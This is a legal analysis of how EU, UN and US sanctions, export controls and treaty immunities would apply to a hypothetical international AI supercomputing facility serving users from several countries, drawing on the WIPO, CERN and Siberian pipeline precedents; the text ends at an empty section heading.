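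The host government couldn't waive the ban by ratifying the facility's treaty. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, and changing this one takes a unanimous decision by all 27 governments. This doesn't settle whether the facility could claim an exemption as an international organisation.

#### The EU has made room for treaty science before

In April 2026 the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) extended an existing ban on accepting Russian money so that it also covers universities and research institutions. A treaty facility with Russia as a member might therefore be unable to accept Russia's annual contribution.

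Three months later the Council softened the rule for three large laboratories. Albrecht vom Kolke, Benson and colleagues (2026), in *EU Adopts 21st Russia Sanctions Package*, explain that authorities may now let European XFEL (an X-ray laser near Hamburg), FAIR (a particle accelerator in Darmstadt) and the ESRF (an X-ray source in Grenoble) accept Russian funding based on international agreements with the Russian government. So the EU is willing to adjust its sanctions for named scientific facilities with treaty commitments. But this exception covers only funding from Russia. Giving Russia access to computing would be a much bigger request, because the ban is meant to keep advanced computing from Russia.

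#### Belarus, and what may come next

The EU sanctions Belarus under a separate law, Regulation 765/2006. The European Commission said in October 2025 that it would mirror "certain" of the new services provisions on Russia, without listing them. The July 2026 package aligned the Russia and Belarus sanctions more closely, according to Steptoe's *EU Council Adopts 21st Sanctions Package Against Russia*. A facility would need to check the regulation before admitting a Belarusian university, and would probably have to refuse.

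The rules change every few months. *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (杨, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the Commission proposed a package that would cut about 60 Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment messaging system. If it is adopted, an authorised Russian user might struggle to pay its bill.

### Does EU export law regulate a log-in?

For users outside Russia and Belarus, the main EU law to check is the Dual-Use Regulation, 2021/821. It controls goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, most of them on a long list in its first annex. Like the older US rules, it mainly regulates what crosses the border. This is how it would apply if the Chinese university ran a job from Shanghai:

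1. The university uploads its program and data. Nothing has left the EU.
2. The chips run the program. They stay in the building, so there is still no export of hardware.
3. The university downloads its results. This can be an export, because the definition includes making software or technology available electronically to someone outside the EU.

The third step needs a licence only if the results contain something controlled. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), the European Commission's guidance for research organisations, defines "technology" as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of goods". A design for a missile's heat shield would very likely qualify, but a simulation of a cheaper fertiliser catalyst is very unlikely to. Basic scientific research and anything already in the public domain are exempt, and the Commission accepts that many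 research activities fall outside the controls.

It is less clear who the exporter is. The definition covers whoever decides to transmit the technology or make it available. The university decides to download the files, but the facility made them accessible to a user in Shanghai. A cautious facility would assume it might be the exporter and ask users, before they start, what they expect to produce.

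The facility can need a licence to help a user even if the user downloads nothing listed. Article 8 of the regulation covers technical assistance related to listed items, including help by phone or online. A provider needs a licence if the authorities have warned it that the items may be for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. If the provider already knows of such a use, it must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Supercomputers are listed items, so some lawyers count access to one as technical assistance.

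The EU's arms embargo on China may not count under the military part of this test. It comes from a political declaration that European leaders made in 1989, but the regulation defines an arms embargo as one imposed by a formal Council decision or common position, by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or by a binding UN resolution. On a strict reading, the declaration is none of these. The part about weapons of mass destruction applies to every country, so a chemistry project would still need review.

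### Göttingen and Sweden read the same law differently

GWDG, the computing centre of the University of Göttingen and the Max Planck Society in Germany, holds that access to its supercomputers can count as technical assistance. Its *Export Control* rules combine the home country each user states with the project leader's classification of the project as civil, dual-use or military. "Dual-use" here means research that others could directly misuse to cause serious harm.

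| Project | User from a country under no embargo | User from a country under an embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | Full access | Limited computing time |
| Dual-use | Full access | No access without consent from BAFA, the German export licensing office |
| Military | Full access | No access |

If the project leader comes from an embargoed country, the restrictions apply to the whole team, and a civil project that wants more computing time also needs BAFA's consent. GWDG shows the restrictions only to the project leader and the people affected.

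This system usefully considers what people do with the computer, but it relies on project leaders to classify their own work, and someone designing a missile would presumably classify the work as civil. It also records citizenship, so a scientist who left an embargoed country years ago may face limits that have little to do with their present employer.

The policy of Sweden's national academic supercomputing service, NAISS (2026), lets people use its services only while they are physically in the EU or in certain other countries, currently including Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The restrictions typically depend on location, affiliation and conduct "rather than citizenship", so a Chinese citizen can log in from Stockholm but a Swede can't log in while on holiday in Kenya.

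NAISS calls this an operational policy, adopted because access "may" fall under the dual-use rules. The regulation itself doesn't require a ban on everyone in Kenya. NAISS serves a mostly Swedish research community, so a simple rule excludes few of its users and saves it from examining every project. A facility meant to serve the world would lose most of its users if it adopted the same rule.

The next table applies each approach to the six users, assuming that they log in from home and that their work is civilian.

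| Approved user | EU law itself | Rules like GWDG's | Rules like NAISS's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan university | Allowed | Full access | Refused |
| Congolese health institute | Allowed | Limited computing time | Refused |
| Malaysian start-up | Allowed, unless its parent is under an EU asset freeze | Full access | Refused |
| Chinese university | Allowed | Probably limited computing time | Refused |
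| Russian state institute | Banned without an authorisation | Banned by Article 5n in any case | Refused |
| Company on the Entity List | Allowed, unless it is also on an EU list | Full access | Refused |

The last row is based on NAISS's contracts with US vendors, which require it to respect US restrictions, as LUMI's do. China is marked "probably" because it isn't clear that GWDG counts the 1989 declaration as an embargo.

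For the start-up, the EU test is wider than the American one. According to Ashurst, the EU counts a company as covered if a person under an asset freeze owns at least half of it or controls it in another way, such as through the right to appoint most of the board. The start-up could therefore be covered even if a parent under an asset freeze owns only 40 percent of its shares.

### Would another host be easier?

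The United Kingdom would still be difficult for Russian users. Its Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 ban providing certain professional services to anyone "connected with Russia". In 2025 these included IT consultancy and design, and renting out chips isn't obviously either, so the Russian institute might have had a better argument in Edinburgh than in Munich. But the British rules also cover individuals who live in Russia or are there at the time, whom Article 5n does not cover. Switzerland usually adopts EU sanctions on Russia, sometimes with changes, through separate decisions under its Embargo Act, which lets it follow the sanctions of its main trading partners.

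Singapore would be an easier host on paper. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers exports of listed goods, electronic transfers of listed technology, and anything meant for weapons of mass destruction. It has no general ban on providing computing to Russians. But in 2022 Singapore restricted exports of electronics and computers to Russia and barred its banks from dealing with several Russian banks, so Russian users could have trouble paying. The United Arab Emirates has no Russia sanctions of its own and mainly enforces UN sanctions lists.

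A treaty body would need a US licence to import B200s into either country, while the hosts that can import them most easily tend to be US allies with strict sanctions on Russia. A facility could locate in Singapore and accept the licensing burden to keep its Russian users, but its European engineers would still have to refuse to help them.

### UN sanctions bind every host

Sanctions imposed by the UN Security Council would apply whichever UN member hosted the facility. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all members must carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 their Charter obligations "shall prevail" over those in any other international agreement. If the facility's treaty guaranteed access to a body that the Council had told states not to help, the host would have to refuse access, and Article 103 would excuse the breach of the treaty.

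In 1992 Libya relied on an aviation treaty to resist the Security Council's demand that it hand over two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing. The International Court of Justice held, at a preliminary stage, that the Security Council's resolution took priority over the treaty. European courts have been less deferential about how the EU carries out such decisions. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled an EU asset freeze on Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN list, because he had had no fair chance to contest it. A user on a UN list might win a similar case against the EU measure, but the host state would still have to carry out the Security Council's decision.

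North Korea is the clearest exclusion, as UN rules tightly restrict its universities' use of a supercomputer abroad. A 2016 UN resolution requires states to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with people or groups that represent North Korea or have its official sponsorship, except for medical exchanges. In sensitive fields, a UN committee must approve any other exception. In the remaining fields, the host state must make a finding that supports the exception and notify the committee in advance. Another resolution from the same year lists advanced computer simulation among the subjects that states may not teach North Koreans if this could help the country's weapons programmes.

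The UN sanctions on Iran are more contested. Most of them ended under the 2015 nuclear deal, but France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered their return, which took effect in late September 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1975* (2025) put them back into EU law within days. The sanctions freeze the assets of listed people and bodies and forbid help with uranium enrichment and ballistic missiles, but they do not ban every Iranian university. China and Russia reject the reinstatement as invalid.

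This disagreement could split the facility's members. Germany would treat the sanctions on Iran as binding and refuse a listed institute, while China could insist that no valid UN sanction existed and that the treaty's promise of access still held. In practice the host would prevail because it controls the building, but the members would still disagree.

None of the six users is Iranian or North Korean. UN sanctions concerning the Democratic Republic of the Congo target armed groups and named individuals, so they shouldn't affect a public health institute.

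### The Russian institute and the Chinese university

The UN has no sanctions on Russia over the war in Ukraine, because Russia can veto them. If the treaty promises access to the Russian institute, Germany, as host, could not use Article 103 to justify refusing it. Article 5n would still require Germany to refuse, so it would have to break either EU law or its promise to Russia. It would almost certainly break the promise, since its own courts and the European Commission would enforce the ban.

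Excluding the institute wouldn't free the facility from the US remote-access rule. If BIS adds users together, the other three users with links to countries under a US arms embargo would still be over the threshold.

European law restricts the Chinese university far less. It could run its chemistry project in Germany without a licence, so long as the project had no link to weapons and the downloads contained no listed technology. The facility should still check the university's name against EU lists each time they change. According to Steptoe, the July 2026 package placed 51 more organisations under tighter export restrictions for supporting Russia's military industry or helping it evade sanctions. Of these, 14 are in China, including Hong Kong. The restrictions apply to goods and technology, so a university on that list could probably still log in, but the facility would have to be much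 more careful about what it let the university download.

The university's partners may be a bigger risk. Suppose the university runs a project with an institute in Novosibirsk and shares the results. Article 5n bans indirect services, so if the computing is partly for the institute, the facility could break EU sanctions while serving a user it was free to admit. The facility would need to ask about partners when it approves a project and whenever a new partner joins.

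## Would a treaty give the facility immunity from these laws?

A treaty could protect the facility from most enforcement, but not its users or the companies that serve it. Under the usual treaty terms, the host state's police couldn't seize the chips and its courts couldn't order the facility to expel a user. But US law would still apply to Nvidia, the maintenance contractor and the bank, and the United States could block the next delivery without entering the facility.

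### What international organisations usually get

The United Nations (1946) adopted a convention on its own privileges and immunities, which became the model for later ones. The *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the Specialized Agencies* (United Nations, 1947) gives nearly the same terms to separate organisations linked to the UN by agreement, such as the World Health Organization. The facility could become one of these agencies, or its members could copy the terms into their own treaty. The facility would probably also have a headquarters agreement, a treaty with its host state that sets out its immunities there.

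| Grant | Key words in the two conventions | What it would do for the facility |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity from suit | "every form of legal process" | No court in a member state could order it to drop a user |
| Protected premises and property | No "search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other form of interference" | Police couldn't enter without consent or take the chips |
| Protected archives | Documents are "inviolable" | Officials couldn't demand the list of users or the job logs |
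| Freedom to move money | No "financial controls, regulations or moratoria of any kind" | It could pay suppliers in any currency |
| Trade exemption | No "prohibitions and restrictions on imports and exports" of articles for official use | It could import and export its own equipment despite a ban |

The protection of property applies wherever the property is and whoever holds it, so it would cover spare chips in a contractor's warehouse. The archives clause may matter more than it seems to, because members that don't want researchers' names given to a foreign government could have the treaty forbid the facility to share them, and the host's courts couldn't compel it to disclose them.

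### Is a user's job "official use"?

The trade exemption looks like the best protection against export controls, but it covers only "articles" that the organisation itself imports or exports for "its official use".

The "official use" requirement is probably the easiest to satisfy. The 1947 convention requires states to interpret its terms in light of the functions that an agency's founding treaty gives it. If the facility's founding treaty lists providing computing to approved users as a function, then running an approved Kenyan university's crop model is part of its official work, even though "official use" more naturally describes office equipment such as a photocopier. The facility would have a weaker case if it rented spare chips to an advertising company to cover its electricity bill.

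The words "imported or exported by" are a bigger problem, because they limit the exemption to the facility's own imports and exports. When Nvidia ships a B200 from Taiwan to Germany, the facility is the importer but Nvidia or a distributor is the exporter. The exemption would lift any German ban on the import but would not change Nvidia's export duties. If the facility instead took ownership in Taiwan and shipped the chip itself, Taiwan would not have to exempt it, because Taiwan is neither a UN member nor a party to either convention. The shipment would also be a reexport under the EAR.

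It's also doubtful that the exemption covers a user's downloads, because a file may not be an "article" and the user, rather than the facility, may be the exporter. The conventions separately exempt an organisation's publications, but a Chinese university's chemistry results, for example, aren't the facility's publications.

The exemption doesn't cover a ban on services. The EU's Article 5n forbids providing computing to the Russian institute, whether or not anything crosses a border. The facility's lawyers could instead cite the property clause, which rules out interference by "legislative action", and argue that a law against serving certain clients interferes with the computer. This argument seems weak, because the other things the clause rules out are all ways of searching or taking property.

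Some organisations get less than the UN does. Under a 2004 protocol, the goods that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, uses for its official activities are free of import and export "taxes, duties and other charges", but that provision doesn't mention bans. A Scottish order, *Schedule 12 European Organization for Nuclear Research*, exempts CERN's goods from bans, except those that arise from European Community law. It also leaves out import and export control, which is reserved to the UK Parliament. If Germany put the same European exception into the facility's headquarters agreement, EU sanctions and export rules would apply in full.

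One protocol that the UK government has published uses broader wording. It exempts another organisation's goods from "all prohibitions and restrictions on import or export", but the exemption covers only goods.

### Immunity does not make an act legal

A diplomat who drives through a village at 100 km/h breaks the speed limit. The police can't prosecute the diplomat, but the limit still applies, and a mechanic who helped break it has no immunity.

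An organisation with immunity from legal process is likewise still bound by the rule, but nobody can enforce it against the organisation in court. The trade exemption removes the rule itself, so nobody breaks the law if the exemption covers a shipment, and a contractor can safely help.

The facility's immunity might not cover its suppliers. Suppose the facility starts serving a large Chinese customer without the US licence it needs. Even if the facility is immune, an engineer who knows the licence is missing and repairs the chips used for that customer could commit a separate violation of the EAR.

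The treaty could override an EU regulation only if the EU itself joined. Germany can give the facility immunity from German courts, but it can't exempt anyone from an EU regulation. Treaties that the EU concludes rank above its regulations, so a sufficiently clear promise of access for Russian users would then prevail over the ban in Article 5n. But the Council of the EU, which passed the ban, would have to approve the treaty.

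### A treaty binds only the states that join it

Section 2 of the 1947 convention requires "each State party" to grant immunities, so it doesn't bind states that haven't joined. CERN faced this limit. For decades its main immunities came from its host states, Switzerland and France, and it needed the 2004 protocol to get similar immunities in its other member states.

The United States joined the 1946 convention in 1970 but has never joined the 1947 one. A facility that was part of the UN itself, as the UN Development Programme is, would therefore have a stronger claim to immunity in the United States than one set up as a specialised agency.

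ITER, the fusion reactor project in southern France, may be the most relevant treaty body because its members include the United States, China, Russia and the EU. Six of its seven members signed a separate agreement on its immunities, while the United States relied on its own statute. ITER's founding agreement also leaves national export controls in place, stating explicitly that no member has to transfer material, equipment or technology contrary to its export control laws.

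### What the United States grants on its own

The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 generally applies to organisations that the United States takes part in and that the President has designated by executive order. A facility without US membership would not normally be covered unless Congress passed a special law.

A designated organisation has the "same immunity from suit" as a foreign government. In 1945 that immunity was almost absolute, but since 1952 the United States has allowed suits over some of foreign governments' commercial activities. Do international organisations get the 1945 immunity or the narrower one?

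The U.S. Supreme Court answered this in *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), a case about a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. The International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank group, had lent $450 million for the plant. Local farmers and fishermen sued the corporation in Washington, saying that coal dust, ash and warm water had damaged their land and fishing grounds. The lower courts dismissed the case because they thought the statute had fixed immunity at its 1945 level.

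The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to one. It read "same" as continually tying the immunity of organisations to that of governments, so that when governments lose immunity, organisations do too. Perkins and Pei (2019) noted in *Jam v. International Finance Corp* that the ruling reversed decades of precedent. Justice Breyer dissented, arguing that Congress had wanted to help international organisations function and to keep the broad promises the United States had made to them.

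The corporation had warned of a flood of lawsuits, but the majority called that concern inflated. A plaintiff still has to show that the case is based on commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. The farmers couldn't show this, and in 2021 an appeals court dismissed their case because the conduct it was mainly based on took place in India.

For the facility, *Jam* matters most if a supplier sues. Private companies also rent out computers and buy chips, so a court would probably call these activities commercial. A Kenyan user complaining about service in Germany would struggle to show a US connection. Nvidia could show one more easily if the facility had signed a contract in California and broken a promise, like LUMI's, to respect US sanctions. A loose precedent is *OSS Nokalva v. European Space Agency* (2010), in which a US appeals court let a New Jersey software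 company sue the agency over its contracts.

The facility's founders could avoid this by writing greater immunity into its charter, but the United States would have to accept that charter. The U.S. Supreme Court stressed that the statute supplies only default rules and that an organisation's charter can specify a higher level of immunity, as the UN's convention does. Even full immunity wouldn't free the facility from its contracts, because the 1947 convention requires agencies to provide another way to settle contract disputes, usually arbitration in practice.

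A criminal case would be harder to predict. US prosecutors accused Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, of helping Iran evade sanctions, and in 2023 the Supreme Court held that the statute on foreign governments' immunity doesn't cover prosecutions. If the facility's immunity matches a government's, its defense to prosecutors' charges might have to rest on older and vaguer court-made rules.

The President can also withhold, limit or withdraw an organisation's immunities under the 1945 statute, and has withheld some from the police organisation Interpol. So the US government could reduce the facility's immunity before enforcing an export rule against it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also put a foreign body on the Entity List without going to court. Immunity from suit offers little protection against a listing, because a listing changes what suppliers may do.

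### Who would still be exposed?

Chip vendors have no immunity. If US law forbids Nvidia to deliver a B200, the facility's treaty is no defence for Nvidia unless US law makes it one. The same is true of a maintenance company, even when it works inside the protected premises. German police might not be able to follow its engineers inside, but US officials could still fine the company in the United States.

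Similarly, the UN's right to move money freely binds governments but doesn't oblige a commercial bank to process a payment that its compliance department objects to.

An American engineer on the facility's payroll could be safer than an American contractor doing the same job, because officials have immunity for what they do in their official capacity, and the 1945 US statute has a similar rule for employees of designated organisations. But the immunity belongs to the organisation, and under the 1946 convention the UN Secretary-General must waive it if it would impede justice and a waiver wouldn't harm the UN. Immunity also doesn't stop a government from freezing an official's bank account, as the United States has done to judges of the International Criminal Court.

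The 1946 convention also protects "experts on missions", people who aren't staff but work for the UN for a time. A similar clause could protect a specialist who visits to fix the facility's cooling system. It would be hard to extend it to users, such as a Chinese chemist who submits a job to the queue, because they are working for themselves.

### WIPO's computers in North Korea and Iran

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN specialised agency in Geneva, inadvertently tested much of this. It helps countries run patent offices and used to supply some of them with computers. By 2012 it had been sending equipment to North Korea and Iran for more than a decade, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Review Of WIPO Shipments To Iran, North Korea Issued*. From 2007 it also supplied the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Iraq, Libya, Sudan and other countries under UN sanctions.

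#### The payment

In late 2011 or early 2012, WIPO sent American-made laptops, printers and servers to North Korea's patent office. The UN Development Programme (UNDP), which was handling the payment, tried to send the Chinese contractor $52,638 through a bank in New York. Payments over $50,000 triggered a routine check (New 2012, *WIPO Seeks To Calm Anxiety About Technical Assistance To North Korea*). Bank of America and the US Treasury's sanctions office then blocked the payment, according to Schaefer (2012) in *U.S. Should Hold WIPO Accountable and Dissuade Future Violations of U.N. Sanctions*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank.

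The UN should have won this argument on the law, because the United States had promised in the 1946 convention to let the UN, which includes UNDP, transfer its funds free of financial controls. But a legal argument with the Treasury could have taken months. WIPO instead paid the contractor through a non-US channel, which was quick because plenty of banks can send $52,638 to China. The facility could also reroute a payment, but it could not switch to another supplier of B200 chips, because only one company sells them.

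#### The legal argument

WIPO's legal counsel wrote in a March 2012 memo that the organisation "is not bound by the US national law in this matter" and that UN sanctions were unlikely to restrict the transfer.

Hewlett-Packard, which made the computers, had no such defence. According to Fox News, the company said the shipments violated its strict ban on exports to such countries. Schaefer argued that WIPO had also broken its contract with the company.

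Under pressure from the United States and other members, WIPO commissioned a three-week outside review by Stig Edqvist, a Swedish detective, and John Barker, an American export-control lawyer. They found that North Korea and Iran couldn't lawfully have bought most, if not all, of the US-origin equipment themselves. Much of it was ordinary office equipment, but North Korea had also received a SonicWall firewall, a network security device that the United States controlled strictly because of its encryption.

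According to Fox News, the reviewers wrote that only the United States could decide whether UN privileges exempted WIPO, or the contractors that bought and shipped the goods, from the enforcement of US export law. This is awkward for any organisation that wants to rely on immunity, because the state with the export rule would be judging its own case.

The reviewers, quoted in The Daily Signal, also pointed out that other organisations with the same immunities often take national technology-transfer laws into account out of respect for their members. They recommended that WIPO require its contractors to get any necessary export licences and that it consider not delivering equipment that a country couldn't legally obtain on its own.

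#### Two answers from two bodies of law

In late September 2012, two UN sanctions committees cleared WIPO. According to WIPO, the North Korea committee found that nothing in the Security Council's resolutions prohibited the programme, and the Iran committee reached the same conclusion about the project there. The North Korea committee warned WIPO to make sure that no person or body on UN sanctions lists was involved, according to North Korea Tech's *WIPO tech exports didn't violate rules finds UN committee*. Intellectual Property Watch's *UN Clears WIPO Shipments To Iran* (2012) reported that the Iran committee thought WIPO should have asked earlier. The same shipment to North Korea would be much harder to defend today, because in 2017 the Council banned most exports of machinery and electrical equipment to the country.

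So the shipments complied with UN sanctions, but much of the equipment would have needed US licences that the recipients had little chance of getting. An approved user of the facility could easily be in the same position.

WIPO seems to have escaped any legal penalty, and its equipment stayed in Pyongyang. According to the Washington Examiner's *Technology for Tyrants*, a WIPO mission there in 2013 confirmed that the patent office had installed the computers and was using them as intended. Immunity seems to have protected the organisation, or at least the United States chose not to test it.

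The programme did worse, because in July 2012, before either committee had ruled, WIPO stopped providing computer hardware in any of its technical assistance, as New (2012) reported in *WIPO Announces New Policy On Assistance To North Korea, Iran*. That assistance had gone to more than 80 countries or patent offices the year before, and most of them lost the hardware even though they had nothing to do with the dispute.

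The facility would have one advantage over WIPO because its chips would stay in its own building, where it could monitor them and cut off a user's access. WIPO had to send people to Pyongyang to find out what had happened to its servers.

### UNDP had been through it already

In an earlier case, UNDP suspended its operations in North Korea in 2007 after allegations about how it handled money and equipment there. An eight-month investigation produced a 353-page report on UNDP's transfers of hard currency and dual-use technology to the country, according to Fox News. WIPO's reviewers copied some of that report's recommendations word for word and thought WIPO probably wouldn't have gone ahead if it had adopted them.

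UNDP had the stronger legal position of the two, since the 1946 convention protects it directly and binds the United States. The affair still led to proposals for stricter checks on sensitive equipment, not a ruling that UNDP could ignore US law. The checks didn't work perfectly. UNDP delivered WIPO's computers from China to North Korea four years later, and WIPO's staff couldn't tell the reviewers whether UNDP had looked into US licences.

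### CERN applies for licences

CERN also has immunities, but its engineers still fill in export forms. CERN's October 2024 guidance for them covers electronics sent from its Swiss site at Meyrin, such as chips that are useful in both missiles and particle detectors because they can withstand radiation.

An engineer who wants to send such a chip abroad has to state its export classification and declare that nobody will use it in a missile. The next step depends on the destination:

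- For 29 countries, including Japan, Turkey and the United States, CERN has a standing licence from the Swiss economics ministry.
- For most others, a second licence covers radiation-tolerant chips that will come back. It excludes countries under Swiss sanctions, as well as Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Moldova and Uzbekistan.
- Anything else needs its own Swiss licence and a certificate from the end user.

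If the item also needs a US Commerce Department licence, the engineer attaches the licence and is allowed to send the item only temporarily. In that case, an international organisation in Switzerland asks for American permission to lend its own equipment to a partner.

CERN's practice of getting export licences doesn't prove that its lawyers think the law requires them. CERN may have a narrower trade exemption than the UN, or it may want to keep its suppliers and its partners' customs officers happy. Treating licensing as ordinary paperwork suits a laboratory that occasionally ships a detector part to a known partner. It would suit the facility less well, because the facility would need to provide continuous access to users whom the United States may not want served.

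### Data embassies

Some states have begun to give foreign governments' computers a kind of diplomatic protection. Luxembourg, for example, hosts a data centre where Estonia keeps copies of important government records, such as its land and population registers. The government could use these copies to keep operating if an enemy occupied Estonia or destroyed its servers.

The 1961 treaty on diplomatic relations protects embassies, but it wasn't clear that it would protect a room of servers with no diplomats in it. Estonia and Luxembourg therefore signed a special agreement in 2017 to protect Estonia's servers in Luxembourg. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the server room without Estonia's consent, and they can't search or seize the equipment. Monaco has since made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg.

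Other countries have tried to do this through domestic law. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that keeps the data of certain foreign cloud customers under the law of their home country. Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in 2025 that would let foreign governments run data centres on Saudi soil under their own laws.

These arrangements protect computers from the host state, but the supplier state's rules still apply. A foreign government's hub in Saudi Arabia would still need a US licence for its B200s. If China turned its university's 150 chips at the facility into a data embassy, German police would have to stay out, but the chips would still count towards the 12 million TPP threshold in the US remote-access rule.

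Data embassies could also weaken a compute cap. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues depends on inspectors being able to see large training runs, which would be easy to hide in a sealed facility. A treaty would have to keep the host's police out while letting its own inspectors in. Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg doesn't have this problem, because it stores records such as the land register, and nobody is worried that Luxembourg can't inspect them.

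### How much could the best possible treaty do?

Suppose the host state and the United States both join a treaty with the most generous wording available. The facility has full immunity, its chips are exempt from all export bans, and its official functions include serving every approved user. The United States would then break the treaty if it blocked the facility's exports of its own chips because of who would use them.

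The 1947 convention also bars a state from withdrawing a privilege just because it thinks an agency has abused it. The state must first consult the agency, then take the matter to the International Court of Justice, and it may withhold the privilege only if the court finds an abuse. With a similar clause, the facility could keep serving a disputed user during the dispute, which might give a user who needs six months of computing enough time to finish.

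Immunity under a treaty would protect the facility better than LUMI or KAUST is protected. It should protect the facility from the host state, whose courts would probably apply it. It would also remove any doubt about the chips already in the building.

A treaty's protection is weaker against the United States. An exemption for exports to the facility doesn't oblige Nvidia to sell, and Nvidia may not want to annoy its own government for one customer. Congress can also override a treaty in US courts by passing a later law, though the United States would still be in breach internationally. A favorable judgment from the International Court of Justice might not help in US courts either. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that one of that court's judgments was not automatically enforceable in the United States.

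Winning would also take time, and chips would fail while the facility waited. The International Court of Justice needed almost nine months for its 1999 opinion on the immunity of a UN expert, which is fast for that court. Meta reported about 220 faults in the chips or their memory during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a facility with 20,000 chips would have about 1,300 faults in nine months. A restart fixes some of these, but others need a new part. A facility that planned to rely on its immunity would be wise to keep a large stock of spares on its premises, where the treaty would protect them.

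## Could the host state tell the facility to ignore US controls?

The host state could pass a law telling the facility to ignore US controls, and its courts could enforce that law inside the country. But the state couldn't make the United States keep supplying chips, and US officials could still punish any supplier that does business in America. The EU has a blocking statute, a law that forbids people in the EU to obey certain foreign laws, but as of December 2026 it covers only US measures on Cuba and Iran. A facility that defied the United States could probably keep most of its B200s running for about five years.

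### Does control follow the chip?

The United States holds that its controls still apply to an item after export. It argues that because it could refuse to export its technology, it may also set conditions on the export, and that those conditions would be useless if the first foreign buyer could ignore them. This is a good argument when Nvidia sells a B200 to a buyer who has signed a contract accepting US rules. It is weaker when a French company designs a chip and TSMC makes it, because the foreign direct product rule then applies only because of the machines used to make the chip. TSMC may have accepted US terms when it bought those machines, but the French company's customers haven't agreed to any.

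The usual objection to US controls on chips abroad is that international law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals do abroad. A chip in Germany is on German territory, and chips don't have a nationality. The European Community made this point in a formal protest to the US in 1982, adding that it knew of no rule that let a state claim power over people abroad because of the goods or technology they held.

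Göcke (2026) notes that the EU has traditionally applied its sanctions only where there is a close link to its territory or its people, whereas the United States has sometimes required no American link at all. The EU now follows this practice less strictly. Since 2024 it has required exporters of certain goods to forbid their foreign customers, by contract, from sending the goods on to Russia. This works much like a US reexport rule, except that the customer has agreed to it.

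The United States can also appeal to national security. International law lets a state punish foreigners for some acts abroad that threaten its security, such as spying or forging its currency. Training a weapons model for a hostile army on US-designed chips could plausibly count. A Congolese malaria project couldn't, so a rule that restricts both because their countries are on a list is hard to defend on national security grounds.

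Trade law has its own security exception, and the United States insists that each state judges for itself when to use it. The host state could challenge a chip ban at the World Trade Organization, where panels have rejected the US position. But the United States could appeal, and the appeals body has had no members since 2020, so the case would probably stall.

No international court has ruled on the foreign direct product rule. The traditional starting point is the 1927 *Lotus* case, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice gave states wide freedom to make rules about events abroad but forbade them to use force or police powers on another state's territory without permission. On that view, the United States may claim authority over the facility's chips but may not seize them there without the host state's permission.

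### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s, western European companies were building equipment for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan barred US companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made equipment under US licences. Many of those companies had signed their contracts before the ban.

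European governments told the companies to deliver anyway. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to ship compressors it had built for the pipeline. Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to forbid several companies from obeying the ban. On the day the French compressors sailed, the US Commerce Department cut Dresser France off from US goods and technology, and it soon did the same to other European suppliers. Dresser France also lost access to its parent's technical database, which was on a computer in Pittsburgh.

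Reagan lifted the ban in November 1982, after five months, and announced that the allies had agreed to coordinate their trade policy towards the Soviet Union. France promptly denied that it had agreed to anything. Gas began to flow through the pipeline in 1984.

So the host governments got their compressors delivered, although the companies suffered somewhat for it, and diplomacy ended the ban. A treaty facility might get similar support if several large US allies belonged to it. But it would lack a practical advantage that the Europeans had in 1982, when a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, had a licence to make the General Electric rotors that the pipeline's turbines needed. No company in Europe can make a B200.

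### A Dutch court looks at the ban

The dispute also led to one of the few court judgments on this kind of US rule. A French company, Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles, had ordered geophones from Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company, for delivery to the Soviet Union. Geophones pick up vibrations in the ground and help geologists find oil. Sensor's ultimate owner was a Texas company, Geosource. When Reagan extended the ban, Sensor said it had to comply, and the French company sued in the district court in The Hague.

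The judge decided *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982) on 17 September. Dutch law governed the contract, but a Dutch court could still take account of a foreign ban that had a close enough connection to the case, as long as international law allowed the ban. The judge considered the possible grounds for it:

- **Nationality.** Sensor was a Dutch company because it had incorporated in the Netherlands. A 1956 treaty between the two countries treated companies the same way, whoever owned them.
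- **Security.** A state may act against conduct abroad that endangers its security, but this ban served a foreign policy aim.
- **Effects.** A state may act against conduct abroad that has direct and unlawful effects at home. Sending Dutch geophones to the Soviet Union had no such effects in the United States.

The judge therefore ordered Sensor to deliver, with a penalty for every day of delay.

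A facility's lawyers would certainly cite the case, but it is fairly weak support. It was an urgent ruling by one district judge, and the US claim in it was based on who owned the seller, whereas the US claim over a B200 depends on the chip's design and manufacture. The security argument is also stronger for AI chips than for geophones.

A similar order might also achieve less today. Sensor had geophones to deliver, but Nvidia's German subsidiary couldn't obey a German court's order to repair the facility's servers if Nvidia had stopped sending it parts.

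### What the EU blocking statute does

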